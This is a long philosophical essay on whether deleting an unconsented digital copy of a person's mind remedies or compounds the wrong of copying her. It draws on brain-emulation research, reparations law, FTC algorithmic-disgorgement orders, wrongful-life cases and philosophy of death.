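# Whether deleting an unconsented digital copy of a mind repairs the wrong of making it or adds to it

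## The copy, the original and what deletion means

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation: scientists would record the wiring of one particular brain and the behavior of its cells, then run a computer model that works in the same way. If minds can run on computers, a good enough model would be a conscious being with the memories and character of the person scanned. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats whether a person would survive the procedure as the key question for anyone considering it. A different problem arises when someone makes a conscious copy without the person's permission, and the person, the copy or both object. Deleting the copy would destroy what is assumed to be a conscious being, though it looks like an obvious remedy because it removes something nobody should have made.

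In this report, the original is the person whose mind someone copied. The copy is the conscious digital mind, with the original's memories up to the moment of the scan. The copier is whoever made or started the copy without consent.

### How copying would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into three steps. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in the living brain to learn how the cells behave. Second, to map the brain's structure, they fix the brain chemically, remove it, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, image the sections under an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron through the stack. Third, they build a model, tune it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

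The mapping step destroys the brain, and researchers carry it out after death, so the original would not be alive to object. Chalmers describes an alternative, nondestructive uploading, in which a noninvasive scanner records the workings of neurons and synapses in enough detail, but he saw no such technology on the horizon. Any case in which the original survives the scan therefore assumes a machine that does not exist.

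The scan produces a saved state, a file from which a computer can start the mind. While the file is in storage, nobody experiences anything. Running it creates an instance, which is one running mind, and the same file can start any number of instances. Each would begin with identical memories and have its own experiences from then on. Discussing AI imitations of people in *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) usefully distinguishes copying a state from copying a trajectory in progress, which forks it. Duplicating a running mind therefore produces two lives with a common past.

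Chalmers imagines that yesterday someone uploaded a man named Dave and left his brain intact. There are now two conscious beings, the original, BioDave, and the copy, DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood. If BioDave burns his hand this morning, DigiDave feels nothing, and by evening they remember different days. This growing difference, or divergence, starts at once but is still small after a day.

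BioDave will naturally think that DigiDave is not Dave. He will regard himself as the original and DigiDave as a side branch, with rights of some kind but no claim on Dave's possessions or friends. But Chalmers, extending Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, raises the possibility that uploading is a case of fission. Parfit considered a person whose two brain hemispheres go on working in separate bodies. He held that the person is identical to neither of the resulting people but survives, in the sense that matters, as both. Chalmers concedes that if Dave survives as both, it is awkward to explain why DigiDave should have fewer rights than BioDave. Philosophers also disagree about the related puzzle of teletransportation, where a machine destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that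 the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies.

Much of the argument about deletion depends only on there being two subjects, the original and the copy. The simpler reading is that the copy is a new person. If the copy is a continuation of the original, some conclusions change, especially those about whose consent was missing.

A larger assumption is that the copy is conscious. Chalmers defends it by imagining that a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job, so the person's behavior never changes. If consciousness were lost along the way, it would have to vanish with the replacement of a single tiny part, or fade while the person sincerely reported that nothing was different. He finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain, in which case a full emulation would have it too. Philosophers who hold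 that consciousness is essentially biological reject that conclusion. If they are right, deletion can't harm the copy, and only the original's complaint is left. The question is harder if they are wrong, because deletion could then harm the copy too.

### What exists in 2026

Nobody has made such a copy, even of a fly. The largest brain map to date, published in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year, scanning each surface and then shaving it off, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a notice from Britain's public research funder, UKRI. In March, the company Eon Systems had shown a model of a fly brain driving a simulated body, which Nexithon Technologies describes in *The Fly in the Machine*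 (2026). Hobbyists later connected the September map to video games. In response, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies" and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report a map of about one cubic millimeter of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. A Stanford initiative plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data collected over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that full fly and zebrafish emulations were three to eight years away and a human one "likely a few decades away." The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) note in *AI Alignment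 vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that research automated by AI could produce emulations sooner than current rates of progress suggest.

Imitations of real people, by contrast, already exist. Brunet mentions agents built from interviews that reproduce a person's survey answers with a substantial fraction of the consistency the person shows when answering twice. These are simulations in the sense used by Zanichelli and colleagues, because they match some of a person's outputs without reproducing the causes inside the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. If an imitation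 of this kind has no experiences, an order to delete it raises no question about its own welfare, but an order to delete an emulation, the kind of copy at issue here, does.

### Ines

Ines goes into hospital for a procedure under general anesthetic and signs a form agreeing to it. While she is unconscious, someone scans her brain in full detail, which no form mentioned, and a company gets the scan. Ines recovers and goes home. That evening the company starts one instance of her scanned mind.

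The copy's last memory is of the anesthetist, and it expects to wake in a recovery room. Instead, it learns that it is running on the company's computers and that Ines is at home with her family. Its surroundings are tolerable, and it runs at ordinary human speed. The speed matters for the dates because an emulation need not run at that rate. In a scenario that Bradley and Saad describe, one goes through about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years.

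Whether the company should delete the copy may depend on how long the copy has existed. After one day, it shares forty-one years of memories with Ines and has one day of its own, most of it spent finding out what it is. After one year, it has routines and probably a few friends, and it may have opinions about its situation that Ines does not share. After ten years, Ines is fifty-one, she and the copy have changed in different ways, and about a fifth of the life the copy remembers belongs to it alone.

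### Objecting, not wanting to go on, and asking for deletion

Suppose the copy tells the company that it never agreed to be made. It is objecting to something the company did in the past, and it could still object ten years later while making plans for the following week. It might want an apology, compensation, or a rule that stops the company from doing the same to someone else. People resent the circumstances of their own births without wishing to die, and it would be no stranger for a digital copy to feel the same way.

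A copy that does not want to go on may be dreading the days ahead, for example because it is lonely or because the company will not let it contact anyone Ines knows. The company could change those conditions. The copy may also not want anyone to act on the feeling, or it may want only to stop for a while.

A copy that asks to be deleted is telling someone who can delete it that it wants its existence to end. It might ask because it is miserable, but a copy that rather likes its life could also ask, because it thinks Ines will have no peace while it is running or because it fears what the company's next owner might do with it. It could also ask for deletion without regretting that it ever existed.

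These attitudes often occur together, so people confuse them, but evidence for one is weak evidence for another. If the company deletes the copy because it hears "I never agreed to this", it is acting on a request that nobody made. Ines may also be furious about the scan and still not want the copy dead. If she does demand deletion, she is asking to end a life that belongs to someone else, unless the copy is a continuation of her.

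### Pause, deletion and full erasure

Pausing the copy stops the instance but keeps its full state. It can resume where it left off, and from its own point of view no time will have passed. Deletion ends the instance and destroys its current state, so it cannot resume. Full erasure also destroys every saved state from which anyone could restart the mind, including the original scan.

Deletion destroys the copy's current state, while full erasure also destroys the hospital file it was started from. Suppose that after one year the company deletes the copy but keeps the file, and the next morning it starts a new instance from that file. The new instance wakes up expecting a recovery room. It has no memory of the year, and the friends the copy made would be strangers to it. The copy that lived through the year lost everything when the company destroyed its current state, and destroying the hospital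 file as well would have taken nothing more from it, unless it cared about what happened to the file. But deletion alone has done very little for Ines, because the company still has her mind in storage and can start it whenever it likes.

A file that nobody runs may still harm Ines, because she has an interest in what the company could do with it, much as a person has an interest in who holds a key to their house. Brunet observes that a dormant checkpoint, his term for an unused saved state, doesn't change an agent's behavior if the agent doesn't know about it. Ines does know about the file, but she would have this interest even if she didn't.

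### Who may have been wronged

The case that the company wronged Ines is straightforward. Someone scanned her without consent while she was unconscious and in the hospital's care. The company can now get at everything she remembers, including other people's secrets, by asking the copy. If the copy refuses to answer, the company can start a fresh instance from the file and try a different approach. Ines has lost control over who may question her mind or put it to work. She may also have to deal with a copy who approaches her sister and sincerely remembers their childhood.

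The company may have imposed a condition on the copy, which wakes up attached to people who already have Ines, in a form it did not choose, and exists only as long as the company keeps the computers running. Bradley and Saad tell the story of Emma, an emulation that a fictional company trains to be safe and useful, and argue that she is plausibly wronged in ten ways: by her creation, by destruction, and by the infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They object to her creation partly because the company makes her for instrumental reasons and, being a company, cannot appeal to the good that human parents find in raising a child. Both points also apply to the company that started Ines's copy. But Emma's makers begin with an average of scans from thousands of eager volunteers, so she has no single original, and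 they copied nobody without consent. If Emma still has a complaint, then consent from the people scanned is not enough to protect the resulting mind.

It is harder to say whether creation alone wrongs the copy. Before the company started the instance, there was no copy to ask for permission, and if the copy's life is worth living, it is not obvious what the copy has lost. Bradley and Saad assume that someone can commit a wrong without doing harm, for instance by taking undue risks that happen to turn out well. If so, even a contented copy could have a complaint. Most of the puzzle goes away if the copy is a continuation of Ines, because the copy is then as much the patient on the operating table as she is, and nobody asked that patient for permission.

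### Two answers

One view is that deletion undoes the act. The company made the copy from something it had no right to take, and it should not get to keep the copy merely because it now exists. Nobody would let a man who secretly took photographs in a changing room keep the prints for that reason. Full erasure would leave the company with nothing of Ines's and the world with one Ines, as before the scan. This view is most persuasive after one day, when the copy has had little time to become someone else.

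On the opposing view, deletion wrongs the same victim a second time. Bradley and Saad count wrongful creation and wrongful destruction separately. They appeal to common-sense morality, which holds that destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there is a special excuse such as self-defense. If a death is measured by the life it takes away, deleting a digital mind could be worse than an ordinary human death, since the mind might have gone on indefinitely. The best defense they find for Emma's makers is that the makers' other mistreatment leaves her worse off alive than destroyed. The company holding Ines's copy cannot use that defense while the copy's life is tolerable. It would be trying to make amends for its own conduct by ending the life of someone who did nothing wrong and who may already have a grievance about being created.

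## What a remedy for unconsented copying would have to achieve

Whether ending the copy's life could count as making amends depends on what amends should achieve. Lawyers have worked this out mostly for injuries, property and disputes between states. In the 1920s Germany brought a case against Poland over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, which Poland had taken from German companies. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1928 that a wrongdoer should do what it can to "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and bring about the state of affairs that would probably have existed without it. In the passage that Trans-Lex reproduces, the judges rejected a result that would have made seizing a factory unlawfully financially indistinguishable from taking it over lawfully. Similarly, if a company could scan patients in secret and then pay each of them the usual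 fee for a scan, scanning without consent would cost it no more than scanning with consent.

Torres notes in *Revisiting the Chorzów Factory Standard of Reparation* (2021) that the standard has long been central to international law. Taken literally, it seems to favor deletion, because the copy is the most obvious consequence of what the company did to Ines. But the copy itself may be owed something, a question that did not arise for the factory at Chorzów.

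### Stopping, restoring, paying and apologizing

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, turned the standard into rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The rules are for states and would not bind the company, but they distinguish several things that people confuse when they talk about righting a wrong.

Cessation means stopping an ongoing wrong. Under the Articles, a breach that consists of a single act ends when the act is done, even if its effects last for years, so there is nothing left to cease. Where circumstances require it, the wrongdoer must also guarantee not to repeat the wrong.

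The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) distinguishes two senses of restitution. In the narrower sense, restitution restores the situation that existed before the wrong. In the wider sense, which is close to the Chorzów formula, it creates the situation that would exist now if the wrong had never happened. The Commission chose the narrower sense because it spares a court from guessing what would have happened otherwise. If someone takes a builder's van and returns it after a year, the return is restitution in the narrower sense, and the builder's lost income is a matter for compensation. The wider sense is more useful for copying, where the question is how Ines and the copy would each have stood without the scan. In either sense, a wrongdoer need not do what is materially impossible, or carry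 a burden out of all proportion to what the wronged party gains by getting restitution instead of compensation.

Compensation is money for any damage that restitution does not repair, as long as that damage can be valued in money. The Commission counts pain and suffering, the loss of loved ones and the affront of an intrusion on someone's private life as such damage, and the last of these describes much of Ines's complaint.

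Satisfaction covers what is left, through an acknowledgement of the wrong, an expression of regret or a formal apology. It can be the only remedy available. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, France agreed with New Zealand to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but let them leave early. By the time an arbitral tribunal ruled in 1990, the three years had run out, so it declined to order the agents back. It awarded no compensation, but it declared that France had broken its obligations and recommended that France put $2 million into a fund for friendly relations between the two countries' citizens.

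### Why a broken duty still matters

These rules list what a wrongdoer owes but don't explain why a duty that nobody can now perform should continue to create new ones. Gardner's *What is Tort Law For?* (2011) offers an explanation that bears directly on deletion, using an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick. A father promises to take his children to the beach today but spends the day helping a student with an emergency. He was justified, and his duty to go today ended with the day. Yet he now ought to take them tomorrow, and it would be odd to think this new duty was unrelated to the old one.

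Gardner distinguishes duties, which a person either performs or fails to perform, from the reasons for them, which a person can satisfy to varying degrees. One reason for keeping the promise was to spare the children disappointment. That reason still applies after the father breaks the promise, and he can partly satisfy it by going tomorrow or on the next sunny day, or by taking them to the ice rink if the weather stays bad. Gardner calls this the continuity thesis: the duty to repair exists to serve the reasons for the original duty as far as anyone still can, by doing the next best thing. Other reasons may outweigh the duty to repair, and usually no later action can fully satisfy the original reasons, which leaves a reason for regret.

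On this view, the next best thing is whatever best serves the original reasons, even if it looks little like what should have happened. Driving the children to the beach at midnight, asleep in the back seat, would resemble the promised trip more closely than an afternoon at the ice rink would, but it would do far less for them. Deletion has a similar appeal, because a world without the copy most closely resembles the one in which the company never scanned Ines. But whether deletion is the next best thing depends on why the company should not have made the copy.

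The Commission treats an apology as a form of reparation, but Gardner thinks it expresses an emotion about what the wrongdoer can no longer correct, and does not itself correct anything. Critics of the continuity thesis have questioned the role it gives to wrongdoing in justifying later duties. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023), in *Private Law and Practical Reason*, a volume on Gardner's work, defends the thesis. The argument about deletion needs only the more modest part of the thesis, that choosing a remedy requires knowing what the broken duty was for.

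### When courts and regulators already order destruction

Destroying the product of a wrong is an ordinary remedy. Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the masters, molds and other articles that someone could use to make more. These two powers correspond fairly closely to deleting an instance and destroying the saved state behind it. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to have an organization erase their personal data if it processed the data unlawfully, or if they withdraw consent and it has no other legal ground for keeping the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. A full scan of Ines's brain would presumably be personal data, so she could ask the company to erase the file.

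The closest precedents are orders from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requiring companies to destroy both people's data and what they built from it. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from information it had collected without the necessary notice and consent, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel. The photo-storage company Everalbum had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC gave it ninety days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from the data, and the law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so. In a case about Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, the order also required a sworn statement that the models had been destroyed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's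 Personal Information* (2022). Similar settlements with the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid followed by the end of 2023.

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. To disgorge is to give up a gain. Rohit Chopra, then a member of the FTC, wrote that Everalbum had to forfeit "the fruits of its deception," in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum. EPIC, a privacy group, gives much the same rationale in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, which says a business should not go on profiting from models it built wrongly. The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* traces the remedy to the old maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong, and it distinguishes orders based on how a company got its data from orders based on how it used a model. Ines's complaint is mainly about how the company got its data, because even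 if it treated the copy impeccably from now on, it would still have built it from something it took from her.

Disgorgement addresses the wrongdoer's position. When Everalbum deleted its model, the people in the photographs got nothing back, though they gained some assurance that the company would stop using what it had taken. Nobody had to consider how deletion would affect the model, because it had no stake in the outcome.

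Writers on "digital duplicates," AI imitations of particular people, are extending this approach to withdrawn consent. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, examine duplicates of Holocaust survivors using a principle that asks for consent to a duplicate's "ongoing use" as well as its creation. They ask whether people can revoke consent, and whether anyone can truly consent to being duplicated, given that nobody can truly consent to being a slave. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* also treats the withdrawal of consent as unresolved. For a withdrawal to take effect, somebody has to switch the duplicate off, which Barnhart, Comerci and Braun (2025), in *Bytes the Dust*, call decommissioning. They think the right way to do this after a person's death may depend on what the duplicate was. A proxy that made decisions in the person's style resembles an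 artifact the person owned, while what remains of an extension of the person is an "informational corpse."

People may owe respect to a corpse, and an artifact's owner may have strong feelings about it, but destroying either one harms nobody inside it. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 23 authors working toward an international consensus, recommends treating duplicates as tools for specific contexts, which rests on the same assumption. That is reasonable for the imitations that exist now.

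If Everalbum's model had been conscious and wanted to go on living, Chopra's argument would still be a good reason to take it away from Everalbum, but not much of a reason to destroy it. When a farmer has kept a man captive and profited from his work, the law can take away the farmer's profits, and it can take away his captive by letting the man go. Destroying the model was a convenient way to deprive Everalbum of it because nobody else had an interest in its survival. Ines's copy has an interest in its own survival, and an order moving it to computers outside the company's control would deprive the company of it just as effectively as deletion.

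### What deletion would do for Ines

The scan of Ines's brain was over within hours, so it is too late to stop it. But the company still holds the file, can still access her memories through the copy, and can still start more instances. Full erasure would end all of this, and so would a narrower order that destroyed the hospital file, barred the company from contact with the copy, and gave the copy an independent host. Destroying the file is the best available guarantee that the company will not start another copy, and it ends no life as long as the company leaves the running copy's own state alone.

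The narrower order fails if Ines objects to the existence of another mind with her memories. If she has a right that no such mind exist without her consent, her lawyer could argue that the wrong continues for as long as the copy runs, and that only ending the copy counts as cessation. This classification matters because the Commission's proportionality limit applies to restitution but not to cessation, so a hostage-taker, for example, cannot argue that freeing the hostages would be disproportionately burdensome.

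The argument that the company is still wronging Ines by running her copy has some force, since the company does act each day by keeping the machine on. But the machine is also keeping someone alive. Suppose a fertility clinic uses a woman's stored eggs without asking her, and a child results. The clinic has wronged her and may owe her a great deal. The child's being alive is an effect of that wrong rather than a continuation of it, and this would still be true if the child needed a ventilator that the clinic was paying for. Ines loses more privacy than the woman does, because the copy has Ines's memories and the child does not have the woman's. That supports stricter limits on what anyone may learn from the copy, but it does not make the copy's existence something the company is still doing to Ines.

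Deletion works best as restitution. If the company erased everything on the first evening, Ines's life would be nearly what it would have been without the scan, apart from her knowledge of it and anything the staff had already learned. Deletion restores less as time passes. Erasing the copy ten years later would still remove something that would not have existed without the scan, but it would not undo the decade in which the copy gained colleagues and friends and Ines lived in a world that included it.

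In international law, the interests of third parties can count against restitution. In the *Forests of Central Rhodopia* case, the arbitrator did not order the return of wrongfully taken forests, partly because they had changed and partly because third parties had since acquired rights in them. The International Law Commission says in its commentary that much depends on whether the third party acted in good faith and without notice of the claim. The copy would meet that test more easily than a commercial buyer, since it did not exist when the company did wrong and has never dealt with the company voluntarily. The proportionality rule helps the copy less, because it is based on how heavily restitution would burden the wrongdoer, and deleting the copy might cost the company nothing or save it money. Unless the rule were amended for minds, it would leave out the heaviest burden, which falls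 on the copy.

Deletion does not compensate Ines and could make compensation harder. She may want to know what the company asked about her and what it found out. The copy was present for every question, and if it were fully erased, she would have to rely on the company's own records. As for satisfaction, she might well take deletion as a sign that the company had finally understood what it did, but she could also take an admission, an apology and a payment large enough to hurt the company as signs of this. Under the Articles, satisfaction must not be out of proportion to the injury, and it is hard to imagine an injury to Ines that would make the death of the copy, a bystander, proportionate.

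If the copy is a continuation of Ines and not a new person, deleting it harms no third party, but it ends one branch of the life of the woman it was meant to help. If the deletion came after one day, the remaining branch would have almost everything she had before the operation, and calling this restitution would make some sense. If it came after ten years, she would lose the ten years of her own life that the copy had lived, as reparation for being copied without her consent.

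### What deletion would do for the copy

The hostage example works differently when the copy is the wronged party. The Commission remarks that cessation and restitution can be hard to tell apart when someone frees hostages, because freeing them both stops the wrong and restores their earlier situation. Killing the hostages would also end their captivity, but it would not count as compliance. Similarly, if the company wrongs the copy by confining it, questioning it and cutting it off from everyone it loves, the company can stop doing those things without deleting it.

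Restitution cannot return the copy to an earlier position, because the copy did not exist before the company started the instance. Nor can it put the copy in the position it would have occupied without the wrong, because without the wrong there would be no copy. Deletion would make the world more like one in which the copy was never made, but it would not restore the copy to anything, and the copy would no longer exist to object.

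The best-known version of this argument is in *Can't Unbirth a Child* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He asks readers to imagine that a lonely conscious AI has made trillions of others, all different people, who are peaceful, able to be happy, and care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes. They ask for the vote. Yudkowsky thinks it would be wrong to oppress them, since they are as much people as humans are, but he doesn't want a galaxy devoted to making cheesecakes. He therefore advises against creating them. Someone who builds a program without consciousness can add it later, but someone who makes a conscious being can't undo that decision. He concludes that people with more power than wisdom should avoid irreversible steps.

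Applying the slogan to Ines's copy takes some care, because Yudkowsky was arguing about whether to build new kinds of minds. He does not discuss copies of existing people or what to do after someone has ignored his advice. The impossibility he describes is moral, since the company could physically delete the copy in a second. It depends on the view that a person who exists has a claim to continue that a merely possible person lacks, and someone who rejects that view will not be persuaded by the slogan. In one sense nobody can undo any wrong, since a burglar who returns a necklace has still burgled a house. But returning the necklace takes nothing from its owner, while deleting the copy takes away its future, whatever that future is worth. Yudkowsky's claim also leaves open whether it could be right to end a life of incurable misery. Deletion might be a relief to the copy, and relief can be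 a good enough reason to delete it even if that doesn't undo the wrong of making it.

Gardner's test gives a more definite answer because it depends on why the company should not have made the copy. Some of the reasons concern Ines. Others concern whoever would wake up on the company's computers, dependent on strangers, separated from a family it remembers, and in existence because it was useful to somebody. Those are reasons to care how the copy's life goes. Once it exists, the company serves them by giving it secure hosting, legal protection, some independence and, if the family agrees, contact with people it loves. Deletion, like the midnight drive to the beach, would not serve those reasons.

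Making the copy may have been wrong because existence itself would be an imposition, a view for which the philosopher Seana Shiffrin has given an influential argument. This is an objection to acting on someone without their agreement, so it counts just as strongly against imposing a death as against imposing a life, even though it might reasonably seem to support deletion. If the copy finds its existence a burden, the objection is a reason to find out what it wants.

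Compensation and satisfaction both need a recipient. The company can't pay a deleted copy or apologize to it, and if it apologized before deleting the copy, the copy would have good reason to doubt the apology.

### Wrongful life and the comparison with nothing

Courts have faced a version of the copy's problem in wrongful life claims. In these claims, a child with a serious condition sues a doctor whose negligence kept the parents from learning of the risk. Had they known, they would have avoided conception or ended the pregnancy. The doctor did not cause the condition. Courts usually measure damages by comparing the claimant's position now with the position the claimant would have been in without the negligence. Here, the child would not have existed without the negligence, so courts using that measure would have to compare the child's life with never having existed.

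In *Becker v. Schwartz* (1978), the parents of a girl with Down syndrome said that doctors had never told the mother, who was 37, about the higher risk at her age or about a test for it. New York's highest court let the parents claim the cost of the child's care but rejected the child's own claim. It said the law is not equipped to compare an impaired life with nonexistence, and that whether it is better never to have been born is "a mystery more properly to be left to the philosophers and the theologians." The English Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in *McKay v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1982). A girl had severe disabilities because her mother caught rubella while pregnant, and the doctors had failed to detect the infection. The judges struck out her claim for having been allowed to be born, in part because they could not value nonexistence and so could not calculate her loss.

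The California Supreme Court found a partial way around the difficulty in *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982). A hearing specialist had wrongly told the Turpins that their first daughter, who had hereditary deafness, could hear normally. Before they learned of the error, they conceived a second daughter, Joy, who was also deaf. The court did not accept that life is always better than no life, but it refused Joy general damages for being born deaf because it could find no rational way to decide whether birth had injured her or by how much. It let her recover the extraordinary expenses of her condition, such as specialized teaching and hearing equipment, because it thought it illogical to let her parents claim those costs but deny them to the child who had the need. Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, arguing that it was inconsistent to award Joy her expenses but refuse her general damages for the same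 wrong.

Mosk had a point about consistency, but the majority's compromise works rather well for the copy. A court could avoid putting a value on nonexistence and make the company pay for what the copy's life requires: hardware, electricity, maintenance, security against theft, and a lawyer. These costs are easy enough to estimate, and they arise only if the copy goes on living. The copy's case is stronger than Joy Turpin's in one respect, because the company started the copy on purpose, while Turpin's doctor misjudged someone else's hearing.

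The judges who refused to compare existence with never existing give no support to deletion either. A court that cannot say a claimant would have been better off never existing can hardly offer nonexistence as a benefit. In any case, deletion would not make it true that the copy had never existed. Unlike a child who was never conceived, a copy that has lived for a year has a life to lose.

Many of the copy's complaints do not require this comparison. If the company spent six months questioning the copy and refused to let it speak to anyone else, a court could compare those months with six months of the same life under decent conditions. If the copy is a continuation of Ines, it did have an earlier position, with a body, a home and a family, and a court could assess its losses from there.

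## What the copy loses when it is deleted

The company could delete Ines's copy without warning, between one processor cycle and the next, and the copy would feel nothing. It would not exist afterwards to miss the days it would have had. So it is reasonable to ask whether the copy loses anything. It is harder to say whether it loses less because Ines is alive.

### Harm without suffering

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death does not harm the person who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument. Only pleasant experiences are good for someone in themselves, and only painful ones are bad in themselves. Death is not an experience, so it can't be bad in itself. Something that is not an experience can still be bad for someone if it causes painful ones, as an infection does. But death causes none, because the person no longer exists to have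 them.

Epicurus's argument leaves out the pain and fear of dying. That is a large omission for most human deaths, but an unannounced deletion involves neither. The only harm he could find in deleting the copy is the dread it would feel if the company warned it, so his argument gives the company a reason not to warn it.

In his 1970 essay "Death," Thomas Nagel replied that things can be bad for people because of what they prevent. An anesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, although the patient never notices the pain's absence. But if the hospital had kept Ines unconscious for an extra week and she had missed her sister's wedding, she would have lost something even if nobody ever told her. According to the deprivation account, which grew out of this reply, death is bad for people when it deprives them of a good future.

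Philosophers measure the loss by comparing the person's whole life as it went with the life they would have had without that death. The encyclopedia's example is Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she would otherwise have had twenty-five good years and then five bad ones, dying is bad for her. If she would have had twenty-five bad years and then five good ones, dying is good for her, provided the bad years outweigh the good. Each comparison is between a shorter and a longer life of Hilda's, so it doesn't require putting a value on never existing. Someone who agrees with the judges in the wrongful life cases that nobody can do that can still hold that the copy loses something when it is deleted.

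Critics ask when the copy suffers this loss. Before the deletion it still has everything, and afterwards it no longer exists to be well or badly off. Some philosophers answer that death harms people in advance, because it means that desires they already have will fail. Others think the harm has no date. In their view, the shorter life is timelessly worse than the longer one would have been, just as six is timelessly less than seven. The second answer seems good enough, because a life can be worse than it might have been without becoming worse at any particular time.

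Deleting the copy would do more than undo its creation. It would stop a life that may be going well and wreck the copy's plans for next week. Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, observed that nobody minds not having existed before birth, and asked why anyone should mind not existing after death. By the same reasoning, the copy was none the worse for not existing on the morning of the scan, so deletion would only return things to how they were. The two cases differ because the copy had no life or plans to lose before the company started it.

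The deprivation account needs some limit on which missed goods count as losses. Most people would have better lives if they were geniuses, yet few would call their ordinary intelligence a misfortune. Nagel suggested that a missed good counts as a loss only if it was possible enough. This matters for digital minds because, as Bradley and Saad observed, they might go on indefinitely. A reasonable measure of the copy's loss is the future it could expect if the people responsible for it treated it decently. It would be odd to say the company took ten thousand years from the copy just because somebody could, in principle, have kept replacing the hardware, and even odder to accept that the copy lost only a month because the company already planned to cut the power then.

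### The copy's ties to its own future

In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan holds that the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on how large the good is and how closely the person is tied now to the person who would enjoy it. These ties include memories, intentions, lasting character traits and continuing consciousness. A fetus has a long future ahead but hardly any ties to it, so it has at most a weak interest in that future. If a death were instead worse the more good life it took away, the worst time to die would be just after beginning to exist. McMahan finds this deeply implausible, because the death of a fetus would then be a much greater misfortune for the fetus than the death of a young adult is for the adult.

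McMahan's discount depends on psychology rather than age, so it doesn't apply to the copy just because the company started it a day ago. The copy woke up with an adult's memories and intentions. It may be halfway through a novel and in the middle of an argument with its sister, or with a woman it thinks of as its sister. It is psychologically connected to its life over the coming year about as closely as Ines is to hers.

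McMahan also thinks these ties exist only when they run through the same functioning brain matter. If a machine destroyed his body and made a perfect replica, he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened to the replica. By the same reasoning, Ines's survival does nothing for the copy. McMahan is writing about brains, and the equivalent of the same brain matter for software is not obvious. If it were the same physical machine, the copy would have no stake of its own in anything that happened after someone moved it to another computer, so an order transferring it to an independent host would not rescue it. A defender of the copy would do better to say that the equivalent is a continuous running process, though McMahan might not accept this.

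### A life not worth starting can be worth continuing

The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He reasons that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Not starting a life therefore avoids all its pains without depriving anyone of its pleasures. This argument does not imply that the copy should be deleted, because Benatar distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. He accepts that some people have lives worth continuing, even though he thinks nobody's life was worth starting.

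His own asymmetry helps explain how that could be. Nobody could be deprived of the copy's pleasures before the company started the instance, but now the copy exists and deletion would deprive it of them. Trifan applies the distinction to disability, arguing that a condition bad enough to make a life not worth starting may not be bad enough to make it worth ending.

McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue in *Better No Longer to Be* that anyone who accepts both Benatar's asymmetry and his bleak view of the quality of human life must also accept that it is better to cease to exist than to go on. Benatar has two replies, which Leak (2026) examines in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* The first is that death deprives people of the good things left in their lives. The second is that death annihilates them, which would count against deleting the copy even if its future were mediocre.

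The case for keeping the copy doesn't depend on who wins this argument. Benatar objects to starting lives because of what they contain, so his critics can reasonably ask whether the same contents are a reason to end them. But the main objection to what the company did is that it used Ines's brain without asking her, which does not make the copy's next ten years any worse. A man whom an English court transported to Australia for a theft he did not commit might, ten years later, have a farm and a family there and no wish to go home. He is owed an apology for the sentence, but its injustice is not a reason to take away his farm.

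Philosophers who reject Benatar's distinction and think any life worth continuing was also worth starting can agree about this. They would only have to explain what the company did wrong without relying on the quality of the copy's life.

### Whether Ines's survival makes up for the loss

So far, the copy's loss looks much like anyone else's. Its deletion differs from most deaths because someone else, the original person, still remembers the same childhood from the inside and intends to do what the copy intended to do.

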